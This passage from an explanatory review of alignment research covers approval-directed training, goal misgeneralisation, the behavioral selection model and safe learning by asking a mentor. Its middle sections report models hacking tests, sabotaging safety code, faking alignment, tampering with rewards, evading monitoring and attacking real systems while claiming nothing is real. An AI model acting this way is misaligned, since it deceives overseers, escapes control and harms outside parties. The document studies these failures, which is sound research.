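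Daniel Filan pressed David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, on these points in a podcast interview. Filan noted that if the rater gave trivial and thorough tests exactly the same score, MONA would not favour either, and the result would depend on what the model tried first. Lindner agreed that the rater probably favoured thorough tests somewhat despite its instructions. He thought this made the rater a fair model of a human judge, who would find trivial tests odd without knowing what was wrong with them.

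Filan's more serious objection, which drew on a 2020 post by Richard Ngo, was that an overseer who predicts outcomes can approve of a reward hack in advance. She might foresee that a business plan will make money, but not that it will do so by fraud. She would object if she foresaw both, and would have no reason to approve if she foresaw neither. Lindner thought a person thinking the plan through was unlikely to predict the profit without the fraud, but that this could happen in a prediction market, where some traders might spot the profitable trick without saying how it works. He said the team had no general answer for how to design approval that avoids this problem.

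Filan thought the famous Go move was a poor example of the capability lost by judging decisions instead of outcomes. Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so a panel of experts might have approved of it. Lindner expected that agents could go well beyond their overseers because judging is easier than inventing. For example, he could recognise excellent research proposals that he would not have thought of himself. Neither had an experiment to settle how far beyond their overseers agents could go, but Filan suggested training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur and seeing how much stronger than the amateur it became.

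Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, doubts that the existing proposals can make an agent both highly capable and approval-directed. He rejects Christiano's plan of having each generation of agents help oversee the next because he doesn't think it would produce very powerful systems. He also discusses two problems that Abram Demski raised in 2018. The first is that a capable agent considers too many plans for a person to rate, so it needs a learned stand-in for the overseer, which may be wrong where nobody has checked it. The second is that if an agent has a physics idea the overseer has never heard of, even an accurate stand-in won't be able to evaluate it.

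Byrnes still thinks the basic idea can work in a capable mind, because he sees something like it in people. Someone who admires an honest friend may refuse to deceive that friend, even when the deception would succeed and win the friend's praise. The plan loses its appeal as soon as the person imagines what the friend would think of it now, before being deceived.

One commenter objected that if the imagined approval drifts from what is good, nothing corrects it. Byrnes replied that he was offering a case to learn from and had no plan for building such a system. He says he doesn't know whether the human example can solve either of Demski's problems.

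## What the system learns beyond the decisions that were judged

Even if designers score every training decision correctly, they can't be sure what a system will do elsewhere, because different motives can lead to the same decision. Suppose the tests in the repair agent's training catch every sham patch. An agent that aims at working programs will attempt genuine repairs, and so will an agent that aims only at passing tests, because only genuine repairs pass. Both earn 0.60 per program. If the designers then move the agent to a project where 95% of sham patches pass the tests, an agent that aims at working programs will keep attempting genuine repairs, but one that aims at passing tests will start writing sham patches.

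More training of the same kind doesn't help. Treat the two aims, A and B, as options with rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$ in the update rule used earlier for sham patches. After $t$ updates, the odds between them are

$$\text{odds}_t = \text{odds}_0 \times e^{\,0.1\,t\,(R_A - R_B)}.$$

If both aims earn the same reward on every training case, the exponent is zero and the odds stay where they started. The system's behaviour on new cases then depends on factors such as its habits before training or which aim its network learns more easily. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system behaves well in training for a reason that leads to unintended behaviour in new situations. An aim or motive here means the kind of result that a system's decisions steer toward, whether or not the network stores a goal or feels anything about it.

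### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Touching the coin ended the episode. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

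The reward was correct throughout training, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. The agents also kept their skills. Under the paper's definitions, an agent that dies or gets stuck is a failure of capability, and goal misgeneralisation occurs only when the agent misses the coin but still reaches the end.

A coin count alone can hide the problem, because an agent running to the right will touch many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Di Langosco and colleagues similarly worked out how often an agent that completely ignored the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it somewhat less often, so they had probably learned a weak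 attraction to the coin.

Varying the training levels fixed the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20% of each training level. Agents trained this way went for the coin wherever it was, including in parts of the level where they had never seen one. This probably worked because an agent that ran for the wall would now sometimes miss the coin and earn nothing.

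This remedy requires someone to know which accidental feature to vary. In CoinRun there is one obvious candidate, but nobody can list everything that happens to accompany reward in the training of a language model. *CoinRun* tested a method that needs less foresight. Its agent kept learning on the test levels without any reward, and it went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. But the method still needs examples of the new situations.

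### Whether reward becomes the aim

The coin and the wall are both objects in the game, but a system that understands how developers train it could also aim at the reward itself. Researchers disagree about how likely that is.

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training is unlikely to produce a reward optimiser, which he defines as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, and those were about rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button strengthens its recent decisions, but it has no reason to press it, because training has never strengthened the aim of getting the button pressed.

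Turner thinks we can't conclude that a system will want reward just because training selects for high reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people don't care mainly about that. If the goal in a game is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects just as much as for getting reward. He also rejects an appeal to the convergence theorems, because they require the learner to keep trying everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

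Turner's claim covers policy gradient methods that don't plan with an explicit model of the world. He thought reward might become a secondary motive. He also accepted that training on tasks as different as solving a maze and writing a sonnet might strengthen thoughts about reward, because reward is common to both. He had not yet analysed systems that start as pretrained language models. Today's chat assistants and coding agents start that way and train on many kinds of task, so his argument is weakest for the systems developers now care about most.

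Paul Christiano replied in the comments that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour the first policy over time. He thought evidence from people was weak, because human brains do much more than search for policies with high reward. He argued that a system would learn to care about the task instead only if the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice.

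Steven Byrnes argued that an agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward, a milder version of Turner's claim. In an agent's first training examples, reward and task completion nearly always occur together, so it might come to want either or both. If it mostly wants to complete the task and becomes intelligent enough to foresee how training will change it, it may avoid trying things that would make it want reward instead.

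Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, proposed a way to reconcile the two positions. Byrnes's story is plausible if doing the task and maximising reward require different actions only in rare and drastic cases, such as seizing control of the reward. It is less plausible if an agent can nearly always earn slightly more by thinking about what the judge will like, as it probably can when people rate its answers. In the formula above, suppose one agent in 10,000 starts out aiming at reward rather than at the task. If aiming at reward earns an extra 0.02 on every task, the two aims become equally common after about 4,600 updates. If it earns an extra 0.35 on one task in a thousand, this takes about 263,000 updates. An agent that avoids those rare tasks altogether is never reinforced for aiming at reward.

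In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes later reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the large class of rewards that depend only on a system's outward actions and their effects, not on what it was thinking. Suppose a judge penalises every theft it notices. Once the system gains reward from an unnoticed theft, following the rule "don't get caught stealing" earns more reward than following "don't steal". Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable system trained this way to behave well when watched and look for chances to misbehave undetected. He thinks people usually avoid this partly because their own brains reward or punish them for what they are thinking. For example, a person might be unable to enjoy planning to deceive an honest friend.

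His argument requires that the system steal successfully at least once in training, or understand enough to work out that theft would be rewarded. He also assumes that the reward could in principle shape the system's reasons, although developers have no reliable way of reading them.

### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put these possibilities into one framework in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. A network contains many patterns of computation that influence its decisions. Reinforcement gives more influence to those that lead to rewarded behaviour, so the patterns that dominate after training should tend to be those whose effects on behaviour led to their own selection.

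For a programming agent, the chain of causes might run from its actions to passed tests, then to reward, and from there to influence over the deployed model. An aim does well in this process if pursuing it also raises the reward. Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motive that can do as well as possible:

- A reward-seeker cares about reward itself. It belongs to a wider class of fitness-seekers, which care about being selected or about something that directly causes selection.
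- A schemer cares about something that being selected would help it achieve later. If it wants a great deal of some resource in the long run, for example, it earns high reward now in order to have influence after deployment.
- A kludge combines many narrower motives, such as passing tests in one kind of task and pleasing a rater in another, which together happen to earn the highest reward.

Unless the reward is perfect, the motive that the developers intended is not among those that earn the most reward. For example, a repair agent that cares about working programs misses out on reward whenever it could have passed with a sham patch but didn't submit one because the program would still be broken.

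All of these systems could behave identically in training. Mallen and Shlegeris propose telling some of them apart with "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer high reward for harmful or unproductive behaviour.

| What the system aims at | Response to an honest test | Behaviour after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The intended task | Declines | Does the task |
| Reward | Takes the reward | Probably keeps doing what training would reward |
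| A long-term goal of its own | Declines, to avoid being found out | Seeks power when it expects to succeed |
| A mixture of narrower aims | Depends on which aims apply | Depends on the situation, and may resemble training |

A schemer and a well-intentioned system give the same answer in the second column, so passing an honest test can't rule out the most dangerous case. Selection by developers has a similar weakness. Companies test a model before release and change its training if they dislike the results, which removes many bad motives but favours schemers that hide well over ones that don't.

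The framework also implies a limit to what process supervision can achieve. When designers reward approved steps instead of outcomes, aiming at those outcomes becomes less useful for earning reward. But Mallen and Shlegeris point out that this does not disadvantage schemers, because a schemer will pursue whatever leads to selection, including an overseer's approval.

Predicting a system's motives also requires knowing where it started, and the framework is less helpful for that. Mallen and Shlegeris expect pretraining to influence models even after a lot of reinforcement, since models never try many of the hacks that would be rewarded. Simplicity may favour motives that cover every situation, while speed may favour narrow habits that need no reasoning about reward or the distant future. One argument for expecting schemers is that many different long-term goals would lead to scheming. A commenter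 objected that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn.

Mallen and Shlegeris accept that the behavioral selection model may fail if each update depends heavily on the ones before it. For example, an agent caught using a crude hack early in training may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. They also say the model leaves out the effect of a system reflecting on its own motives, and the follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* calls this the most important omission. The model is therefore better for listing the motives that training could produce than for predicting which one a company will get.

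### Learning to cheat at programming

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The paper tests whether reinforcement strengthens only the exact behaviour it rewards, by examining whether a model that learned to cheat on programming tests also misbehaves in other situations.

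Researchers taught a pretrained model about three ways of passing tests without solving the problem, such as exiting before the tests could run. Some versions of the model learned about these hacks from invented documents added to their training text, and others from a prompt. The researchers then trained the models by reinforcement on real Anthropic programming environments where the hacks worked. As expected, the models learned to use the hacks.

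The models also began to misbehave on unrelated tests, and this misbehaviour rose sharply at about the point in training when they learned to hack. In one test, the researchers asked a model to work on code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. In another, they asked a model simple questions about its goals, and in about half of its answers it planned in its private reasoning to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Training on the documents alone did not have this effect, so knowing about the hacks was not enough to cause it.

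After ordinary safety training on prompts that resembled conversations with a chat assistant, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Mallen and Shlegeris treat this as an example of a motive that applies only in some contexts. The mistake is the same as in CoinRun, because the training covered one kind of situation and did not determine how the model would behave in others.

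Changing the instructions without changing the rewards produced the most informative result. When the training prompt said that hacking was acceptable, the model still hacked in over 99% of attempts, but its misbehaviour on the other tests fell by 75–90%. By contrast, models that learned to cheat despite a strict prohibition became more likely to sabotage and lie, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

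The researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. When a model hacks despite instructions forbidding it, reinforcement can strengthen disobedience as well as hacking. A model whose instructions permit the same hack is not disobeying them. Pretraining text may also link cheating with other bad conduct, so learning to cheat could make a model more likely to engage in that conduct too. Neither a count of rewarded hacks nor the reward function would distinguish the two models.

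Other results support the idea that associations learned from text affect behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to hack but contained no examples of it. Some documents made the models hack more afterwards, and others made them hack less. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

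Anthropic reports that developers can't easily choose a good inoculation prompt in advance, because how strongly a prompt elicits the bad behaviour only roughly predicts how well it will work. In some cases, training for longer on the same data weakened the effect. Permitting the hack may stop the habit from spreading, but the model still learns it, so someone who uses the model in an environment with weak tests could still get a sham patch.

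### How well the result replicates

MacDiarmid and colleagues used models and training environments that outsiders can't examine. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They trained the models on hard programming problems with the same three hacks available. For comparison, they trained other copies the same way but disabled the hacks.

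When the prompt described the hacks and prohibited their use, all four models learned to hack under most of the penalty settings the researchers tried. When the models' only information about the hacks came from invented documents, both Olmo models learned to use them, but the GPT-OSS models did not.

The effects on other behaviour were uneven. The researchers averaged six tests into a single misalignment score, which reached 12.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on the documents. About five sixths of that score came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague in 65% of trials. A second run of the same model did so in 39% of trials. In the prompted experiments, the highest misalignment score was 6.4%.

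The 7-billion-parameter model drifted slightly toward misalignment even without any hacks, so its increase over that baseline was less clearly significant than the 32-billion-parameter Olmo's. In two of the four models, training on the documents raised misalignment before reinforcement began, contrary to the original finding. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned than its baseline. Hacking can therefore spread into other misbehaviour in open models too, but how far depends on the model and the test.

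Golechha and colleagues also found that a penalty for moving away from the starting model could change what a hacking model wrote in its reasoning. With the penalty, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo learned to hack while claiming to solve the problem properly. Without it, the model reasoned openly about the hack and showed more misalignment elsewhere. The researchers suggest that the undisclosed hacks were closer to memorised routines, which would be less likely to affect other behaviour. If so, the runs that showed less misalignment elsewhere may also have had less trustworthy reasoning.

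### A model trained on 80 hackable environments

In August 2026, Anthropic described a larger experiment, in which it trained a model from Opus, its line of larger Claude models, on 80 of its own environments. It chose environments that models had hacked in a real training run or that reviewers had found hackable. Anthropic calls the resulting model Hacker-Opus and considers it a plausible example of what training would produce if the company had put little effort into preventing reward hacking. The environments themselves rewarded hacks, so the model did not need invented documents about them.

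Hacker-Opus learned to hack, and in simulations it went much further to get a high score. It broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to get an answer key, including systems it had described as real. It tampered with its own reward function, tried to get around safety monitoring, and gave dangerous advice when it expected a grader to reward this. Another language model simulated the results of these actions, so they damaged nothing outside the experiment.

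The clearest measurement comes from a simplified simulation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A model could get the answer to its task only by attacking a simulated outside company. Anthropic reports that the hacking model did so in 38% of runs (error bar about 26% to 52%), while eight of its production models never did. The attack was deliberately easy so that the test would measure willingness more than skill.

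The production models differ from Hacker-Opus in many ways, so the better comparison is with the same model before it trained on the hackable environments. This earlier version never carried out an unauthorised attack in Anthropic's simulations. That is convincing evidence that the training caused the change, though it doesn't show how much hacking during training it takes to change a model's behaviour like this.

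Hacker-Opus's written reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader, but the model appeared aligned when no grader was evident or when misbehaviour would not have earned a high score. Anthropic found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current episode. Ordinary evaluations would have missed most of the problem because they rarely offer a high score for doing something terrible.

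This supports Christiano's prediction more than Turner's, because tampering with the reward function gets the reward without completing the task, which is close to Turner's own definition of a reward optimiser. But Turner had allowed that this kind of system, which began as a language model and was trained on a broad set of tasks, might be an exception. His argument that selection for reward need not produce a desire for reward still holds. In CoinRun, for example, agents learned to run to a wall.

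Hacker-Opus also fits Mallen and Shlegeris's description of a reward-seeker, whose danger depends on whether it can detect something to gain. But a mixture of narrower habits might produce the same results. A model could learn to satisfy any grader it detects without pursuing reward in general, and good behaviour when no grader is present doesn't distinguish the two explanations. The results also don't support the claim that training on outward behaviour must produce a schemer, because as far as Anthropic could tell, the model had no long-term goal to scheme for.

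The training was also an extreme case. Anthropic chose every environment because a model could cheat in it, but rewarded cheating is rare in the company's production training. Anthropic has not published a comparison of models trained with increasing amounts of hacking, which would show how much hacking is dangerous.

### The incidents that reward hacking doesn't fully explain

Real incidents provide a harder test of these explanations. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The cases involved four models and seven evaluation runs. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

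The assessment identifies two problems, recklessness (a willingness to cause harm to finish a task) and biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the model continue). In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding that the real internet was a simulation. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion about 1% of the time.

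The model's stated belief about whether its target was real also had little effect on what it did. Anthropic replayed the incident from the point where the model settled on a harmful plan, and added evidence that its surroundings were real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It abandoned the original route only when told outright that it was dealing with a live system. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% if it came three steps earlier. This looks more like a habit of persisting with a task and finding excuses to do so than the pursuit of a hidden long-term goal. The assessment likewise found no aims beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt to conceal what the models had done.

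Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. If reinforcement had rewarded such reasoning overall, the reasoning should have become more common during training. Across five models, an automated classifier flagged mild forms of it in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes. The rate fell during the training of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 and stayed roughly flat for the other three.

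| Model | Early in training | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

These figures are evidence against the idea that reinforcement steadily taught the models to make excuses, but they don't rule out a subtler effect. An average over many environments can hide a few where excuses are rewarded, and the classifier can only flag reasoning that the model writes down. Anthropic is also unsure how closely the mild forms relate to the severe one. In any case, when the problem is goal misgeneralisation, the rate of bad behaviour in training is a poor guide to behaviour in new situations. For example, a CoinRun agent's training record would not show that it was heading for the wall instead of the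 coin.

The content of the flagged reasoning is more troubling than its frequency. For Mythos 5, the most common kind was an argument that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. It appeared in 42% of flagged episodes, or about 1% of all episodes at the rates in the table. This is the distinction between doing wrong and getting caught that worries Byrnes.

Anthropic also suggests that its models may have learned in training to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by claiming that nothing was real. Most of these episodes were computer tasks in which a fault had made the intended solution unavailable. The model was correct, because it was using mock websites. If nearly every training environment is a simulation, a model that assumes it is in one will rarely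 be wrong during training, just as an agent that ran to the right always found the coin.

The simulated replications suggest that Mythos 5 and Hacker-Opus had different problems. In a replication based on the real incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Yet it never attacked in the Hugging Face scenario, while Hacker-Opus attacked in 38% of runs. In every run with severe harm, Mythos 5 had said that the systems, or the people it dealt with, weren't real. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right to believe they were in a simulation.

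The company still suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models try to break out of test environments more often than others, though it says cheating in training is not the only cause of the incidents. The experiments show fairly directly that rewarding enough hacks can make a model dangerous well beyond the tasks where it learned them, but it is still a hypothesis that this happened in the real incidents.

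### Training on when to stop

Adding the missing situations helped in CoinRun, and it also helped with biased reasoning. Anthropic built "alignment environments", which include ordinary tasks made impossible by a legitimate obstacle. The model earns the reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. For the repair agent, this would be like including bugs it can't fix and rewarding it for honestly reporting that it couldn't fix them.

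To measure the effect, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through its reinforcement learning and trained a copy with a wider range of these alignment environments. It then ran 60 simulated tests designed to provoke biased reasoning, which a grader scored from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The midway version averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the copy about 2.8. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 later averaged below 2, although their training differed in other ways.

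The comparison is fairly direct because both copies had the same starting point, but it covers only one pair of training runs. The tests were also simulations, in a domain where models often behave worse because they treat nothing as real. A model that learned to stop at the obstacles in its training might still fail to recognise a different obstacle.

Anthropic had earlier trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early examples of these environments and another without them. The second version was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Weak evidence also suggested that the environments made the model lazy. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that removing the environments was a mistake that probably contributed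 to the model's unusually poor behaviour, and that the environments were not a major cause of the laziness.

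## Decisions that cannot be undone or that change the judge

The CoinRun agents that ran for the wall could have learned to look for the coin if their training had continued on levels with the coin elsewhere. They would have missed some coins first, but that would have done little harm. Many of the faults described so far have the same remedy. If people keep judging what a system does in use and retraining it on those judgements, a bad habit does harm only until retraining corrects it. But this doesn't help when one mistake does damage that no later training can repair, or when the system's decisions change the judgements used to train it.

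### The case for repeated correction

In 2021 Christiano gave the strongest argument for relying on repeated correction, but he limited it to what he called the low-stakes setting. There, any small number of decisions matters very little, and people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. An assistant that answers questions about a shop's opening hours is probably in this setting, while a system that runs a power station is not.

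Let $T$ be the total number of decisions, and let $k$ be the delay, the number of decisions the system makes before it is trained on the results. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system gives output $y$ at decision $t$ and an aligned system, one that behaves as intended, makes every later decision. Then $\rho$, the most that one decision can matter, is the largest difference that the choice of output can make to $U_t$.

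Imagine that an aligned system makes all the decisions, and then replace its outputs $y^*_t$ with the real system's outputs $y_t$ one at a time, starting with the first. Each replacement costs $U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)$. Since $U_t$ already assumes aligned decisions from then on, no loss counts twice, and the total shortfall is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\,U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\,\big].$$

This turns a long chain of decisions, each affecting the next, into a series of separate decisions with separate losses. Theorists know how to bound such a sum when the loss is convex, meaning that it is bowl-shaped in the learner's parameters. If the learner moves downhill with step size $\eta$, its total shortfall against any fixed policy is at most

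$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta\, G^2\, T}{2},$$

where $D$ is the distance from the starting parameters to that policy's parameters and $G$ is the size of the steepest slope. Small steps make the first term large, because the learner takes a long time to arrive. Large steps make the second term large, because the learner overreacts to each result. The best compromise gives a shortfall of $DG\sqrt{T}$. The slopes grow in proportion to $\rho$, and waiting for feedback adds at most a factor of $k$, so Christiano's bound is of order $\rho k \sqrt{T}$.

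The table ignores constants and sets $k$ to 100.

| Most one decision can matter ($\rho$) | Decisions ($T$) | Bound on total shortfall | Bound per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 100 million | 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 10 billion | 100 |

With $\rho = 1$, the total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the loss per decision shrinks. With $\rho = 10{,}000$, the bound is uninformative at either scale if a typical decision is worth about 1. The bound would fall to 0.01 per decision only after $10^{16}$ decisions.

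Designers can partly control both $k$ and $\rho$. Retraining after every 10 decisions instead of every 100 improves the bound as much as making 100 times as many decisions. The people running a repair agent can lower $\rho$ by releasing its patches to a few users first and keeping backups. If the agent has permission to delete the backups, $\rho$ is large again, however often they retrain it. A more capable system can also have a larger $\rho$, because it can do more with a single decision.

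### What the argument assumes

In the low-stakes setting, designers don't have to predict how a system will behave in new situations, since they can train it on those situations as they arise. They still have to judge its decisions correctly. If every estimate of $U_t(y)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the bound on the shortfall per decision becomes

$$\frac{\rho k}{\sqrt{T}} + 2\varepsilon,$$

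and more decisions shrink only the first term. Tests that pass sham patches have a large $\varepsilon$, so frequent retraining on them would only teach the repair agent to write sham patches sooner. Christiano accepted that nobody can compute these utilities exactly, partly because the best decision may depend on facts that people learn years later. He therefore lowered the target to doing as well as an aligned system in expectation, given what it is possible to know at the time. His purpose was to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, which he had not solved.

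The loss also has to be convex, or behave as if it were. Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so a learner that adjusts a table of probabilities directly can meet this condition, but a neural network can't because its loss is not convex in its weights. Christiano answered that poor optimisation would limit aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best policy that training can find. He also thought the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with such a bound.

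That reply is plausible, but it weakens the conclusion. A company choosing between a trained system and its own staff needs to know how the two compare, and the staff may do better than any policy that training can find. Learning can also be very slow even with two options and a correct reward, as in the earlier policy-gradient example.

Finally, the argument assumes that the harm from bad decisions stays limited until retraining corrects the behaviour. This requires that no system can corrupt its training or seize control of resources before then.

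Christiano thought a system could be unsafe even when the stakes were low. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change could only happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people couldn't understand what the AI systems were doing, things could still go badly wrong one piece at a time. Suppose each of a repair agent's patches makes the code slightly harder to maintain, a loss of 0.05 that nobody notices. Over a hundred million patches, the total loss is 5 million, five times the bound in the table. Retraining wouldn't reduce it, because no judge would have counted it.

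### When one trial is fatal

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called Heaven or Hell. A learner has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it has no way to know beforehand which is which. If it chooses wrongly, no later decision can help. With rewards of 1 and 0, its regret over $T$ steps is then $T-1$, and no learning rule can guarantee lower regret.

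The convergence theorem for Q-learning doesn't apply here, because this learner can't return to the start and try the other action. Some definitions of regret don't capture this problem, because they compare the learner with a reference policy only in the situations the learner reaches. Under such a definition, a learner in Hell incurs no further regret, because every action there is equally bad.

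An average risk that shrinks toward zero is also too weak a goal when errors cannot be undone. Suppose the average risk of disaster per decision falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ decisions. Over a million decisions, it is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without a disaster is about 1 in 22,000. A safe learner has to keep the total risk low over all its decisions, including those it makes while learning.

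People usually deal with such risks by asking someone who knows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that can do the same. At each step it sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what the mentor would do there. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the chance of avoiding it altogether is the product of the payoffs. The learner never observes these chances. Its regret is

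$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(\text{mentor's action}) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(\text{learner's action}).$$

The aim is for both this total and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to approach zero as $T$ grows.

### Why occasional help may not be enough

The paper first proves that, in general, a learner cannot be guaranteed to avoid catastrophe if it asks its mentor for help on only a vanishing share of steps. In the worst case, its regret approaches 1, so catastrophe is nearly certain even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

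The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action. An answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are a million decisions and 30,000 sections, and each wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 120,000. A learner that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest and is wrong about half the time, so it takes around 480,000 small risks. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%. Each mistake is minor, as in Christiano's slow deterioration, but here the accumulated risk is of a sudden disaster.

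Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy must come from a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples. And it must be reasonably safe to reuse the mentor's advice in similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this second condition local generalisation, and require that for some constant $L$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert,$$

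where $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$. In other words, the advice that was right in $x'$ becomes riskier in $x$ only gradually as the two situations grow less alike.

The learner gives each candidate policy a weight, lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers, and uses the weights to propose an action. It then finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the learner asks for help. It also occasionally asks at random, so that the weights keep improving. Adjusting the weights limits how many mistakes the learner makes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Multiplying these two limits gives a limit on the total risk beyond the mentor's own, and this limit approaches zero as $T$ grows.

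The 2025 paper extends this guarantee to tasks where the learner must earn reward as well as avoid disaster, and where its decisions affect the situations it meets later. Because the learner never observes the payoffs, it behaves the same way whichever outcomes count as catastrophic, so the same guarantee holds for all of them. Plaut and colleagues use this to show that the learner's situations stay nearly as good as those the mentor would have reached, and that it acts nearly as well in them as the mentor would. The average shortfall in reward therefore approaches zero even when some errors are permanent.

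### The price of asking

The learner must ask for help many times for the guarantee to hold. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the share of decisions on which the learner asks for help falls only as about $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The table uses this formula and ignores constants, which can make the true figures much worse.

| Numbers describing a situation | Asks in 1 million decisions | Asks in 100 million decisions | Decisions before it asks 10% of the time |
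|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 1.0% | 10 thousand |
| 2 | 10% | 4.6% | 1 million |
| 10 | 53% | 43% | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | $10^{202}$ |

This happens because the learner begins with no knowledge and has to ask questions across the whole range of situations. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting from existing data would help considerably. They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use, partly because it also needs a lot of computation.

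A harder problem is that the learner must recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no current method does. A system that mistakes a dangerous new situation for a familiar harmless one won't ask for help when it most needs it. In the cybersecurity incidents described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly made this kind of mistake, taking the real internet for a simulation.

The theorem also compares the learner only with its mentor. If the mentor would approve a sham patch, the learner can approve it too without incurring regret. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy showed earlier that a learner can eventually do better than an imperfect mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. But that result assumes finitely many situations and hypotheses about the world.

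### Feedback that the learner can change

Asking for help and retraining both depend on people's answers continuing to honestly reflect what they want. A system that can influence those answers may weaken the correction it receives.

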